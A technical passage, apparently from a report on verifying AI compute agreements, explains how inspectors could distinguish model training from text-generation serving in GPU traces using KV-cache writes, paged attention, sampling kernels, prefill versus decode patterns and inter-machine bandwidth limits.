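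TraceLens recognizes communication kernels by the `nccl` in their names, but some don't have it. vLLM has its own all-reduce, which Xu and colleagues switched off so that every collective would go through NVIDIA's NCCL library. On an ordinary vLLM server, TraceLens could count vLLM's own all-reduces as computation.

Other communication uses no kernel because GPUs have copy engines, separate hardware that moves data while the main processors keep computing. PyTorch can use them for weight all-gathers within one machine. AMD's guide describes a similar option for gradient reduce-scatters, in which small kernels still do the additions. VCCL, a library in use on production training clusters, moves sends and receives within a machine to copy engines. It raised training throughput by up to 5.28%, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025). So developers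 have a commercial reason to remove these kernels even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

An inspector can't recover a missing message size from the kernel's duration. A collective starts on each GPU when that GPU is ready, so its recorded time includes waiting for the others. The inspector would need traces from all the GPUs to separate the wait from the transfer.

### Training without gradient reduction

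Training on a single GPU has no gradient reduction, because there are no gradients from other GPUs to combine. One GPU can train more than tiny models. For example, Llama 3 8B's weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 128 GB, and NVIDIA's B200 has 185 GB of memory. But training on one GPU is slow. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume for their treaty, one H100 would take about sixteen weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

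Much larger runs can also do without gradient reduction if they use only one copy of the model. Kundu and colleagues tested their model's predictions against published training times, including those for a GPT model with about a trillion parameters on 512 A100s. That run split each layer across eight GPUs and divided the layers into 64 groups, so one copy took all 512 GPUs. With no second copy, the GPUs had no gradients to combine, except perhaps for a few weights that several of them shared. The trace of such a run would contain all-reduces for the split layers and transfers between groups, but both also occur in serving. To recognise the run as training, an inspector would have to rely on backward kernels, weight-gradient GEMMs, and gradients sent back towards the first layers.

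### Limiting the bandwidth between machines

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues suggested capping the bandwidth between groups of chips to prevent large training runs, instead of using the difference in traffic to detect them. The cap could still allow inference, because servers that hold separate copies of a model exchange little data, while training copies have to exchange gradients. Scher and Thiergart developed the theory behind this proposal.

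Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype on two machines with two A100s each. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with FSDP sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines, while text generation averaged around 10 kB/s. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 MB/s, peaking at about 700 kB/s. Their monitor counts bytes at the network card, so it works without kernel names. But it runs as software on the developer's own machines, and they acknowledge that its reports would be trivial to fake.

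DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains independently and synchronizes only occasionally, was also tested as a way to evade detection. Synchronizing every 500 steps cut traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the synchronizations because they produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s.

A hard bandwidth cap would slow DiLoCo much more for larger models. Synchronizing the 16 GB of an 8-billion-parameter model at 1 MB/s takes about 4.5 hours. If the 500 steps between synchronizations take 1.4 hours, a run that waits for each synchronization would keep about a quarter of its normal speed. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, each synchronization would take more than two weeks. Compressing the updates would reduce the slowdown in both cases. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test low-rank fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which may need much less traffic between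 machines.

In Bonato and colleagues' model, cutting bandwidth to 20 gigabits per second made Llama 70B training nearly 30 times slower but hardly slowed Grok-1 training. The Grok-1 result doesn't necessarily undermine the proposal, because the lowest bandwidth they modeled, 10 gigabits per second, is still 1,250 times the proposed limit.

Deciding where to draw the boundary is harder. In the prototype, the main text-generation test ran on one machine, so the traffic between GPUs sharing a layer never crossed the rate-limited boundary. But one copy of a larger model may need many machines. If prefill and decode ran on opposite sides of a 1 MB/s limit, the 1.07 GB cache from the earlier example would take 18 minutes to transfer. The boundary therefore has to enclose everything that serves one copy of the model, and the GPUs inside it can also train. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume,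 72 H100s inside one boundary would reach 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's upper threshold, in a little over five months.

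## Paged attention and management of the key-value cache

Most of the signatures so far identify training. An inspector can also look directly for signs of text generation, because a server needs kernels to write, read and move its KV cache.

### Why generation keeps a cache

In an attention layer, the GPU compares a token's query vector q with the key vector k of every token so far, then uses the results to average the tokens' value vectors v. For vectors of length d, the weight of token t and the output o are

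```
aₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ / √d)
o  = Σₜ aₜ·vₜ
```

The layer uses each token's query only once, but it uses the token's key and value for every later token. In a model that generates text, the keys and values don't change as the text grows, because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. The engine can therefore compute them once and keep them.

If a model writes a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt using a key-value cache, it processes the prompt once and then one new token per pass, for a total of 1,499 tokens. Without the cache, it would process 1,000 tokens in the first pass, 1,001 in the second and so on, for a total of 624,750, or about 417 times as many.

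The cache takes up a lot of memory:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the engine stores both a key and a value. Heads are parts of an attention layer that work in parallel on shorter vectors. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, because groups of four query heads share one. With 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token needs

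2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, one sequence would need 17.2 GB of cache, more than the 16 GB the weights take up. Older models used more memory per token. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculate 800 KB per token for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, in which query heads don't share keys and values.

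The formula doesn't apply to models with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that stores one compressed vector per token in each layer. In vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support*, most MLA decode kernels with a specified size use 576 numbers per vector. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 1,152 bytes per layer, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Blocks and the block table

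The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so earlier engines reserved one contiguous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest answer allowed. In the systems Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held keys and values.

Their solution, paged attention, borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the cache into blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, and puts them wherever there is room. A block table for each sequence lists where its blocks are. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, each block holds four tokens and the prompt has seven:

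| Step | Tokens in the cache | Block table |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 7 | 7, 1 |
| First decode pass | 8 | 7, 1 |
| Second decode pass | 9 | 7, 1, 3 |

The first four tokens are in physical block 7 and the other three in block 1, which has one free place left. The first decode pass fills that place, so the second needs a new block, and the engine assigns block 3. If B is the block size and positions start at 0, the token at position t is in slot

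slot(t) = table[⌊t / B⌋] × B + (t mod B)

The ninth token, at position 8, is in slot 3 × 4 + 0 = 12, and the third token, at position 2, is in slot 7 × 4 + 2 = 30.

In a decode pass, the attention kernel uses the same formula as ordinary attention but looks up the addresses of the keys and values in the table. For each entry, it fetches the keys in that block and multiplies them by the new token's query to get scores. It converts the scores from all the blocks into weights, then fetches the values block by block and adds them up using those weights.

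Paged attention limits wasted memory to part of each sequence's last block, so more requests fit on a GPU at once. Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this method and measured two to four times the throughput of earlier engines at the same latency.

Sequences can also share blocks. If a user asks for two answers to one prompt, both block tables can point to the same prompt blocks. Before the engine writes to a shared block for one answer, it copies the block. If the GPU runs out of blocks, the engine can move a whole sequence's cache to host memory, or delete it and recompute it later in a single prefill.

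### Kernels that write, copy and convert the cache

The cache write is the most regular of these operations because it normally happens in every attention layer on every pass. In vLLM's FlashAttention code, `reshape_and_cache_flash` takes the new keys and values and a list, `slot_mapping`, that gives each token's slot. vLLM's *triton reshape and cache flash* has a kernel for the same operation, named `reshape_and_cache_kernel_flash`.

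Whether a server copies or moves cache blocks depends on how people use it. vLLM's *paged attn* contains `copy_blocks` and `swap_blocks`, and Modular's *kv_cache* documents another engine's `copy_kv_pages_d2h`, which copies from the GPU to the host. These names are good evidence of serving when they occur, but a lightly loaded server may never need to move a block. Block copies can also appear under generic names. For Intel's Gaudi chips, vLLM's *cache ops* copies blocks with the PyTorch operators `index_select` and `index_copy_`, which many other programs use.

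Engines can also quantize the cache, storing it in fewer bits. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the cache for Llama 3.1 8B to about 66 kB per token. vLLM has a kernel that converts keys and values to 8 bits as it writes them. A separate 4-bit kernel first applies a Hadamard rotation, which is another reason not to treat that rotation as proof of 4-bit training.

Quantizing the cache can also add kernels that are hard to recognise. In *When a Faster Kernel Doesn't Speed Up Serving*, Chen, Wang and Fang (2026) ran the MLA model Kimi K2.5 on eight AMD GPUs with SGLang, another open-source serving engine, and traced the same workload with a 16-bit and an 8-bit cache. The 8-bit trace contained 50,256 extra conversions before cache writes and 92,704 when reading the cache back. The profiler recorded all of them as `aten::copy_`, PyTorch's ordinary copy operator.

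Chen and colleagues identified the conversions by comparing the two traces and then finding the responsible lines in SGLang's source code. The number of conversions to 8 bits also equals the number of cache writes, as expected if each write needed one. An inspector with only one trace and a list of kernel names would probably have dismissed the conversions as routine copying.

Developers can merge the cache write with a neighbouring operation, so a separate write kernel may not exist. Modular has a GEMM that computes queries, keys and values together and writes the keys and values directly to the cache. For DeepSeek V4, vLLM's *fused compress quant cache* describes a kernel that compresses, normalizes and rotates the keys before inserting them. The kernel's name contains `kv_compress_norm_rope_insert`, so a search for "cache" would miss it. vLLM's interface for attention code also lets the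 attention call include the write.

| Task | Examples of names | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Write keys and values | `reshape_and_cache_flash`, `reshape_and_cache_kernel_flash` | vLLM |
| Quantize and write | `quantize_and_insert_k_cache` | vLLM, for DeepSeek V4 |
| Read back and convert | `dequantize_and_gather_k_cache` | vLLM, for DeepSeek V4 |
| Convert to or from 8 bits | `aten::copy_` | SGLang, in Chen and colleagues' trace |
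| Copy or move blocks | `copy_blocks`, `swap_blocks`, `copy_kv_pages_d2h` | vLLM, Modular |
| Read the cache in attention | `FlashAttnFwdSm90`, `mla_a8w8_...` | vLLM, SGLang |

### Paged reads without "paged" in the name

In early versions of vLLM, an inspector could have distinguished decode from prefill by searching for "paged" in kernel names. According to *A Code Walkthrough of vLLM Paged Attention*, decode used kernels named `paged_attention_v1` and `paged_attention_v2`, while prefill used a function from the FlashAttention library. vLLM's *Paged Attention* still explains the original kernel but carries a warning that the explanation no longer describes the code in use.

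Because paging changes only the addresses, developers could add it to general attention kernels as an option. vLLM now calls `flash_attn_varlen_func` and passes it the block table. Training code can call a function of the same name, without a block table, to process documents of different lengths together. The attention kernel in vLLM's sample profile is `FlashAttnFwdSm90`, a name that doesn't indicate whether the kernel read a paged cache.

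The names also depend on the GPU. By default, vLLM tries FlashAttention first for standard attention on NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper chips, and FlashInfer, another kernel library, on the newer Blackwell chips. *Attention Backends Deep Dive* lists SGLang's defaults as FlashAttention 3 on Hopper and, for standard attention on Blackwell, kernels from TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving engine. TensorRT-LLM also has a FlashInfer option, which NVIDIA describes as supporting a paged cache and merging rotary embedding into the attention computation. FlashMLA, a kernel for DeepSeek's attention design, requires a block table even though "paged" isn't in its name. One of the AMD options in vLLM's *Beyond Porting* still uses a separate decode kernel called paged attention.

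Input shapes are more dependable than these names. In pretraining, attention receives queries and keys for the same tokens, so a batch of 8,192 tokens has 8,192 of each. In vLLM, the key input is a layer's entire key cache, with dimensions blocks × tokens per block × key-value heads × head dimension. If a server running Llama 3.1 8B set aside 50 GB for the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, that input would be about 23,800 × 16 × 8 × 128 on every pass, even when the GPU was processing only one new token. The call would also include a table of integers with one row per sequence.

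Graph replay doesn't always remove these shapes from a trace. vLLM's piecewise mode calls attention through PyTorch each time and replays graphs for the rest of the model. AMD notes that a trace can then retain shapes and call stacks only for attention kernels, if the profiler recorded them.

Some software reads the cache outside the attention kernel. In Hugging Face's *Paged attention*, the path for batches with many prefills uses a version of `flash_attn_varlen_func` that can't read a paged cache, so separate code reads and writes the cache and passes ordinary keys and values to attention. The inspector would have to look for the operations that gather blocks before each attention call.

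### Counting passes through the model

Call counts can show how regularly a GPU wrote to a cache. The cache-writing kernel takes only 0.7% of GPU time in vLLM's kernel summary, but its count fits well with those of other kernels:

| Kernel | Calls | Calls ÷ 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache write | 18,880 | 590 |
| Rotary embedding | 18,912 | 591 |
| Activation function | 18,912 | 591 |
| Addition and normalization | 37,824 | 1,182 |
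| Forward attention | 21,312 | 666 |

vLLM's documentation doesn't name the model in the profile. If cache writes and rotary embedding each run once per layer, the number of layers must divide both 18,880 and 18,912. The largest number that does is 32. Smaller divisors such as 16 are possible too, but the example commands on the same page use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The profile therefore fits about 590 passes through a 32-layer model. The normalization count supports this, because a Llama model normalizes twice per layer and 1,182 is twice 591.

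The one pass without cache writes may have been a profiling run, for which vLLM's attention code returns zeros without computing attention. The count of 21,312 attention calls doesn't match either 590 or 591 passes, and the summary contains no explanation for the difference.

The number of passes doesn't give the number of tokens, since one pass can serve a single user or hundreds. The ratio of cache writes to rotary-embedding calls is more useful. It is 99.8% here, so nearly every pass wrote to a cache. If the GPU had spent half its passes training a similar model, those passes would have added rotary-embedding calls but no cache writes, and the ratio would have been about 50% or lower. An inspector using this ratio would have to count every kernel that does rotary embedding, because the training code might use a different one from the serving code.

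### Training and inference without a cache

Ordinary pretraining does not need to keep a KV cache between passes. The training code may keep a batch's keys and values for the backward pass, but it can discard them after that. The next batch contains different text, and once an optimizer step changes the weights, the old keys and values would no longer match the model.

Cache writes are therefore strong evidence that a GPU was generating text, but they don't show why. A developer may generate samples to check a model's progress during training, and reinforcement learning trains on generated rollouts. A developer could also disguise a training run with little extra computation by adding useless cache writes. To catch this, an inspector could check that attention calls regularly read the cache, that the number of writes fits the number of passes, and that no backward pass appears in the same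 trace.

The absence of paged attention is weak evidence against serving, because an engine can manage a cache without it. *vAttention* (2024) keeps the cache contiguous in virtual memory and uses the operating system's memory mechanisms to supply physical memory as the cache grows, so attention kernels can read it without a block table. TensorRT-LLM's basic attention option also uses an unpaged cache, although NVIDIA doesn't recommend that option for production. In a simple PyTorch program, the cache may appear only as `aten::cat` operators that append one token's keys and values on each pass.

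Some inference needs no key-value cache. Encoder models, which many companies use for search or classification, process a whole text in one pass and return a vector or a label. vLLM's attention code handles encoders separately and skips the cache write. vLLM also has a *custom op* for attention "without any cache" in the part of a multimodal model that processes images. Whether a service writes a cache depends more on the type of attention than on the product. A text-embedding service built on a generative model may still write one because it runs the same attention code as text generation.

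Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine the whole image over a series of passes. Every part of the image can change on each pass, so keys and values from the previous pass are out of date. Some software reuses them anyway to save time, but ordinary diffusion doesn't require it. AMD's trace tool supports xDiT, an engine for serving diffusion models, so an inspector could come across traces from these models.

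| Workload | KV cache kept between passes | Token sampling | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Almost always | Yes | No |
| Embedding or classification with an encoder | No | No | No |
| Image generation by diffusion | Usually not | No | No |
| Ordinary pretraining | No | No | Yes |

The two workloads in the middle of the table are not training, although their traces also lack a KV cache. To distinguish them from training, an inspector has to confirm that a long enough recording contains no backward operators or weight-gradient GEMMs.

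### Sampling kernels

Text generation also has to choose each new token. At the end of a pass, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The engine turns the scores into probabilities, often with a temperature T that controls how random the choice is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Many engines then remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes the last one. The engine rescales the other three probabilities to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16 and uses them to draw one token at random.

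Pretraining computes probabilities over the same vocabulary but doesn't draw tokens from them. Sampling therefore helps distinguish serving from pretraining, as the cache write does, and several engines have dedicated code for it. Morph's copy of vLLM's source code has a file named `sampler.cu` among the GPU kernels, and GitCode's *torch binding*, for Huawei's Ascend chips, refers to `apply_top_k_top_p_custom`. vLLM (2026) says that HPC-Ops, a library Tencent uses in production, covers sampling along with attention and GEMM.

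Sampling is easier to miss than cache writing because it normally happens once per pass, while a 32-layer model writes to the cache 32 times. No sampling kernel appears among the nine entries in vLLM's printed summary. An engine that always picks the most likely token doesn't need random numbers and may use only a generic operator such as `aten::argmax`.

A search for "topk" can also produce false matches, because mixture-of-experts models use the same operation to choose experts. Chen and colleagues' 8-bit trace has 50,872 calls in its `TopK` category and exactly twice as many expert GEMMs (101,744). The 16-bit trace has the same ratio. Each expert layer uses two of these GEMMs, so the `TopK` calls were almost certainly choosing experts, which training also has to do.

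If the trace records tensor shapes, they can distinguish expert selection, sampling and the loss calculation. Expert selection uses one score per expert, such as the 192 in the Tencent model that vLLM describes. Sampling uses one score per vocabulary entry, or 128,256 for Llama 3.1 8B, with one row per sequence in ordinary decoding. The loss calculation in training has equally long rows but needs one for nearly every token in the batch.

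The chosen tokens also have to leave the GPU. In the design by Kwon and colleagues, the GPUs send them back to the scheduler after every pass. With 64 sequences, each pass copies 64 integers, which the trace may record as a memory operation. This copy alone is weak evidence of serving, because training code also sends small results, such as the loss, to the host.

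## How prefill kernels differ from decode kernels

Prefill and decode both write to the KV cache, so an inspector can't tell from cache writes which phase a trace recorded. The phase matters because prefill is much closer to training than decode is. Prefill can send thousands of tokens through the model at once, with nearly the same kernels as the forward pass of training. Decode sends a few tokens per sequence at a time, which there is no reason to do in ordinary pretraining.

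### Query length

Query length is the number of new tokens per sequence that attention processes in one pass. Every token of a prompt needs its own query, so prefilling an 8,192-token prompt means a query length of 8,192. In decode, only the newest token needs a query, so the query length is normally 1.

AMD's *Inference performance analysis in TraceLens* (2026) gives the arithmetic for one sequence in one attention layer. If keys and values have the same head dimension d, it comes to

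operations = 4 × N_Q × N_KV × H × d

The number of operations in attention is proportional to the query length, the number of tokens in the context and the number of query heads. When a whole prompt is prefilled, causal masking halves this number, because no token attends to later ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, attention over an 8,192-token prompt takes about 550 billion operations. Decoding the next token takes about 134 million, but the GPU still has to read the keys and values of all 8,192 tokens.

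In a 16-bit format, this prefill performs about 3,300 operations per byte moved, and the decode pass performs 4. The decode figure is 4 because Llama groups its query heads, and each key and value that the GPU reads serves four of them. Adding users doesn't raise this figure, because each sequence normally has its own cache.

### Splitting the cache across the GPU

A GPU divides each kernel's work among its streaming multiprocessors, and an H100 has more than a hundred of them. In prefill, a long prompt has enough queries to occupy them all. In decode, according to NVIDIA, engines traditionally gave one multiprocessor to each attention head of each request. A single request to a model with 32 query heads would then occupy only 32 multiprocessors. If eight GPUs shared the heads, the request would occupy only four on each GPU.

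Dao, Haziza and colleagues (2023), in *Flash-Decoding for long-context inference*, put the idle multiprocessors to work by splitting the cached keys and values into chunks. One kernel computes attention over all the chunks in parallel. For each chunk j, it stores an output oⱼ and a number Lⱼ, the logarithm of the sum of the chunk's exponentiated scores. A second kernel then combines the chunks:

o = Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ) · oⱼ / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

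If the exponentiated scores add up to 3 in one chunk and 1 in another, the first chunk's output gets a weight of 3/4 and the second's gets 1/4. The weighted sum equals attention computed over the whole cache at once. For very long sequences, Dao and colleagues measured up to eight times faster generation with CodeLlama 34B.

The method leaves a pair of kernels in the trace, a long one followed by a short one. The 8-bit trace from Chen and colleagues probably contains such pairs. Its decode kernel, `mla_a8w8_qh16_qseqlen1_gqaratio16`, ran 1,464 times at 125 microseconds per call (`qseqlen1` means a query length of 1). The same category contains another 1,464 calls that took only about 5 microseconds each, as one would expect of a combining step. The 16-bit trace has the same pattern, with a main kernel named `mla_dec_stage1_bf16_a16w16_subQ16_mqa16`.

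vLLM's Triton attention code splits the KV cache only for decode-only batches that would otherwise leave part of the GPU idle. Large decode batches use the same unsplit kernel as prefill, so they don't need a second kernel to combine partial results.

### Separate kernels and shared kernels

TensorRT-LLM has different kernels for the context phase (prefill) and the generation phase (decode). NVIDIA's *Multi-Head, Multi-Query, and Group-Query Attention* describes a fused context-phase kernel that uses FlashAttention for longer sequences, and extra kernels that apply rotary embedding and fill the cache. The generation phase uses a masked multi-head attention kernel, which applies rotary embedding itself. Some models whose query heads share keys and values can use an alternative kernel called XQA. A single PyTorch operator wraps both phases, so an inspector has to look at the kernels below it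 to tell which phase is running.

| Software | Attention in prefill | Attention in decode |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM | Fused context kernel | Masked multi-head attention or XQA |
| vLLM on AMD, three-path option | `flash_attn_varlen_func` | `pa_fwd_asm` |
| vLLM on AMD, for DeepSeek-style attention | `flash_attn_varlen_func` | `mla_decode_fwd` |
| SGLang on AMD, in Chen and colleagues' 8-bit trace | `flash_attn_varlen_func` | `mla_a8w8_qh16_qseqlen1_gqaratio16` |
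| vLLM, Triton option | Unified kernel | Unified kernel, sometimes split |

Some of these names are functions that launch kernels, so the kernel names in a trace may differ.

Prefill and decode don't need separate kernels. In vLLM's tests on AMD GPUs, one single-kernel option came within about 5% of the three-path option's throughput. A shared kernel may still use different settings for each phase. By default, vLLM's Triton kernel processes cached tokens in tiles of 32 during prefill and 16 during decode for data types of at least 16 bits.

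The launch grid, which sets how many copies of a kernel's program run, can also reveal the phase. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes a design in which the grid depends on the number of query blocks, which in decode equals the number of sequences. This clue may not last, because vLLM (2026) describes a newer version that always launches the same number of copies, which suits graph replay better.

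### Arithmetic intensity of a linear layer

Query length also affects the GEMMs, because it determines how many tokens share each read of the weights. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) gives the standard formula for the work and memory traffic of a GEMM. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, M tokens and 2 bytes per number, it becomes

```
operations = 2 × M × 4,096 × 4,096
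bytes      = 2 × (M × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 + M × 4,096)
intensity  = 4,096 × M / (4,096 + 2M)
```

The three byte terms count reading the input, reading the weights and writing the output. With 64 tokens, the intensity is 262,144 / 4,224, or about 62 operations per byte. With 15,872 tokens, as in NVIDIA's training example, the intensity is about 1,800.

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a kernel depends on the GPU's ridge point, which is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For an H100 working in BF16, this is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KernelSight-LM*, predict a kernel's duration by taking the longer of its arithmetic time and its memory time, then scaling up for inefficiency. They use separate predictors for prefill attention and decode attention. Without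 the scaling, an H100 needs at least the following times for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer:

| Tokens in the pass | Typical source | Operations per byte | Minimum time | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decode, one user | 1 | 10 µs | Memory |
| 64 | Decode, 64 users | 62 | 10 µs | Memory |
| 1,024 | Short prefill | 683 | 35 µs | Arithmetic |
| 15,872 | Long prefill or training | About 1,800 | 540 µs | Arithmetic |

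Going from 1 token to 64 adds almost no time to a decode GEMM, because the GPU spends nearly the whole call reading 34 MB of weights. The call's duration is therefore a poor guide to the number of users, but it does limit how many tokens the GPU could have processed. At an H100's peak rate, a 10-microsecond call for this layer can't have handled more than about 295 tokens. An inspector who knew the matrix size could therefore rule out a long prefill or a large training batch, even if graph replay had removed the shapes.

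The layer becomes limited by arithmetic at about 345 tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the threshold at about 295 because it counts only the weights. At that point, Llama 3 70B decode reads more data from the cache than from the weights if contexts are longer than about 1,400 tokens, so decode as a whole is still limited by memory.

Libraries can choose different kernels for prefill and decode. With one token, the multiplication reduces to a matrix times a vector (GEMV), but the kernel's name may not contain "gemv". In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found that kernels labeled GEMM were computing these matrix-vector products. The hardware padded each product to a tile eight columns wide, so its counters showed about 8 operations per byte when only 1 was useful.

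### Measured kernel time by phase

Ma and colleagues profiled one prefill step of 4,096 tokens and one decode step after a 1,024-token prompt for several models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200. GEMMs took 57–75% of GPU time in prefill and 65–72% in decode. These ranges overlap, so an inspector couldn't tell the phases apart from GEMM's share alone. The same was true in Wang and colleagues' A100 tests, but the kernels used the hardware very differently in the two phases.

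| Measurement by Wang and colleagues | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte in Llama 3 8B's feed-forward layers | About 95 | About 8 |
| Share of GEMM stalls caused by busy arithmetic units, Llama 3 8B | About 37% | 3–4% |
| Time for one pass, Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU | 1.24 s for 4,096 tokens | About 45 ms for one token |

The first two rows require hardware counters, which an ordinary trace doesn't include. The last row needs only start and end times.

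Gaps between kernels can also help distinguish decode from prefill. In Ma and colleagues' tests, decode kernels were running for less than half the time when answers were about 1,000 tokens long, because the GPU kept waiting for the CPU to launch the next kernel. Graph replay shortens these gaps, but they ran vLLM without it.

The balance between phases varies widely between serving traces, so a scarcity of decode kernels is weak evidence against serving. In AMD's example from the first section, only about 3.5% of steps involved prefill. Chen and colleagues' 8-bit trace is nearly the reverse. It has 50,256 cache writes but only 1,464 calls to the decode kernel, so if each runs once per layer, only about 3% of passes used decode attention. The 92,704 conversions on reading support this. SGLang's code converts two tensors per layer when it extends a prompt, so they correspond to 46,352 layer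 passes, or 92% of the cache writes. Decode attention took 0.02% of GPU time.

### Passes that mix the phases

With continuous batching, an engine admits new requests while others are still decoding. Suppose 63 sequences are decoding when a 2,000-token prompt arrives. The next pass can process all 2,063 tokens, and each linear layer handles them in one GEMM with 2,063 rows, because every token uses the same weights. These GEMMs look like prefill GEMMs, so the 63 decode tokens can be identified only from the attention kernels, and may not be identifiable there if a unified kernel handles attention for both phases.

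Chunked prefill splits a long prompt across several passes. If an engine cuts an 8,192-token prompt into four equal chunks, the last one has 2,048 queries but 8,192 keys. Its attention covers a rectangle, where the new tokens attend to the 6,144 earlier ones, and a triangle, where they attend to one another. In vLLM's three-path option on AMD GPUs, this work is called "extend" and has its own path, which reads the cached part in segments and merges the results with `merge_attn_states`, using the same method as Flash-Decoding. A merging kernel can therefore belong to prefill as well as decode.

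*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports that chunking helps most when users can tolerate some delay and answers make up most of the traffic. Mixed passes are likely to be common on such servers.

Speculative decoding raises the query length above 1. A method that takes less compute, often a small model, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. With 64 sequences and four tokens each, the 4,096 × 4,096 linear layer processes 256 tokens, and its intensity rises from 62 to about 228. With eight tokens each, it reaches about 410, above the H100's ridge point. Attention may still use a decode kernel. PyTorch's *FlexAttention Part II* uses the same decode kernel for queries of one and two tokens.

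When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the decode machines run small GEMMs and read the KV cache, while the prefill machines run almost nothing but large forward passes. According to *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), prefill time depends on batch size and prompt length, while decode time depends on batch size and cache length. Decode attention should therefore slow down gradually as answers get longer and the cache grows. Decode machines are easy to distinguish from training machines, but prefill machines are the hardest part of a serving system to distinguish from them.

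### How TraceLens splits a trace

AMD's TraceLens separates mixed steps from decode-only steps by reading labels that the serving engine writes into the trace. Each label covers one execution step and gives the number of prefill and decode requests and the number of tokens in each group. A more detailed version includes sums of query and context lengths, which let TraceLens calculate attention's operations and memory traffic without each request's length.

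The tool first looks for the steady state, the stretch with the most simultaneous requests. Within it, the tool selects a window whose share of mixed steps is typical. If the user supplies the benchmark's settings, AMD calculates the expected share as

share = 2C / (L × (1 + R))

C is the number of simultaneous requests, L the maximum answer length and R the shortest answer length as a fraction of L. Setting C = 32, L = 1,024 and R = 0.8 gives the 3.5% mentioned above. AMD's benchmark tool Magpie can add a report on prefill alone.

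This procedure suits engineers who want to speed up a server. An inspector would also need the parts it discards, because a GPU could do unrelated work before or after the busiest period. The labels also come from software that the developer controls. If the trace includes shapes, the inspector can check the labels against the GEMMs. A step labeled as having 2,063 tokens should contain GEMMs with 2,063 rows, apart from any padding.

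Prefill and decode are sometimes visible in a trace even without labels. AMD's *Profiling Llama-4 inference with vLLM* sends 64 prompts of 2,000 tokens and requests ten output tokens for each. The trace shows a burst of prefill kernels, a clear gap, and then a burst of decode kernels. However, this benchmark sends its requests together. On a busy server, new prompts arrive during decoding and would fill the gap.

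### Prefill and the forward pass of training

If a server prefills 8,192 tokens and a training run processes the same number with the same model, the forward GEMMs inside each layer have the same shapes. Both workloads use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They also use the same normalization, rotary embedding and activation functions. PyTorch's FlexAttention has one implementation described as "optimized for prefill & training" and a different one for decode.

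High arithmetic intensity doesn't distinguish prefill from training. AMD's *Analyze traces with the TraceLens SDK* lists GEMMs whose dimensions match the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 73,728 tokens in a pass. Two have the shapes of forward multiplications, and a third sums over the 73,728 tokens, as a weight-gradient GEMM does. All three perform about 5,865 operations per byte, because the formula for intensity is symmetric in the three matrix dimensions. Intensity can distinguish decode from training, but to tell prefill from training, an inspector has to look at what surrounds the large GEMMs.

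| Feature | Prefill for text generation | Forward pass of training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Writes to it | Normally has none | Developers can merge or imitate the writes |
| Output layer | Usually one row per prompt | A row for nearly every token | Only some GPUs may run it |
| Intermediate results | Discards or overwrites them | Keeps many for the backward pass | Recomputation reduces what training keeps |
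| Loss | None | Compares predictions with the actual next tokens | Fusion can hide the kernel |
| Tokens per pass | Varies with the prompts | Usually constant | A busy server can fill a fixed limit |
| Attention | Can have more keys than queries | Usually has equal numbers | Whole prompts also have equal numbers |

The output layer is probably the most useful of these differences if the trace includes shapes. Like the sampling and loss calculations, it needs only one row per prompt in a server but one for nearly every token in training. AMD's list contains a GEMM that multiplies all 73,728 tokens by an 8,192 × 128,256 output matrix. A server prefilling the same number of tokens as nine 8,192-token prompts would need only nine rows.

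This test has exceptions. A server has to compute the other rows if a user asks for the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. If the developer has divided the layers among GPUs, only the GPUs with the last layers run the output multiplication, so an inspector looking at the other GPUs would have to rely on the remaining differences.

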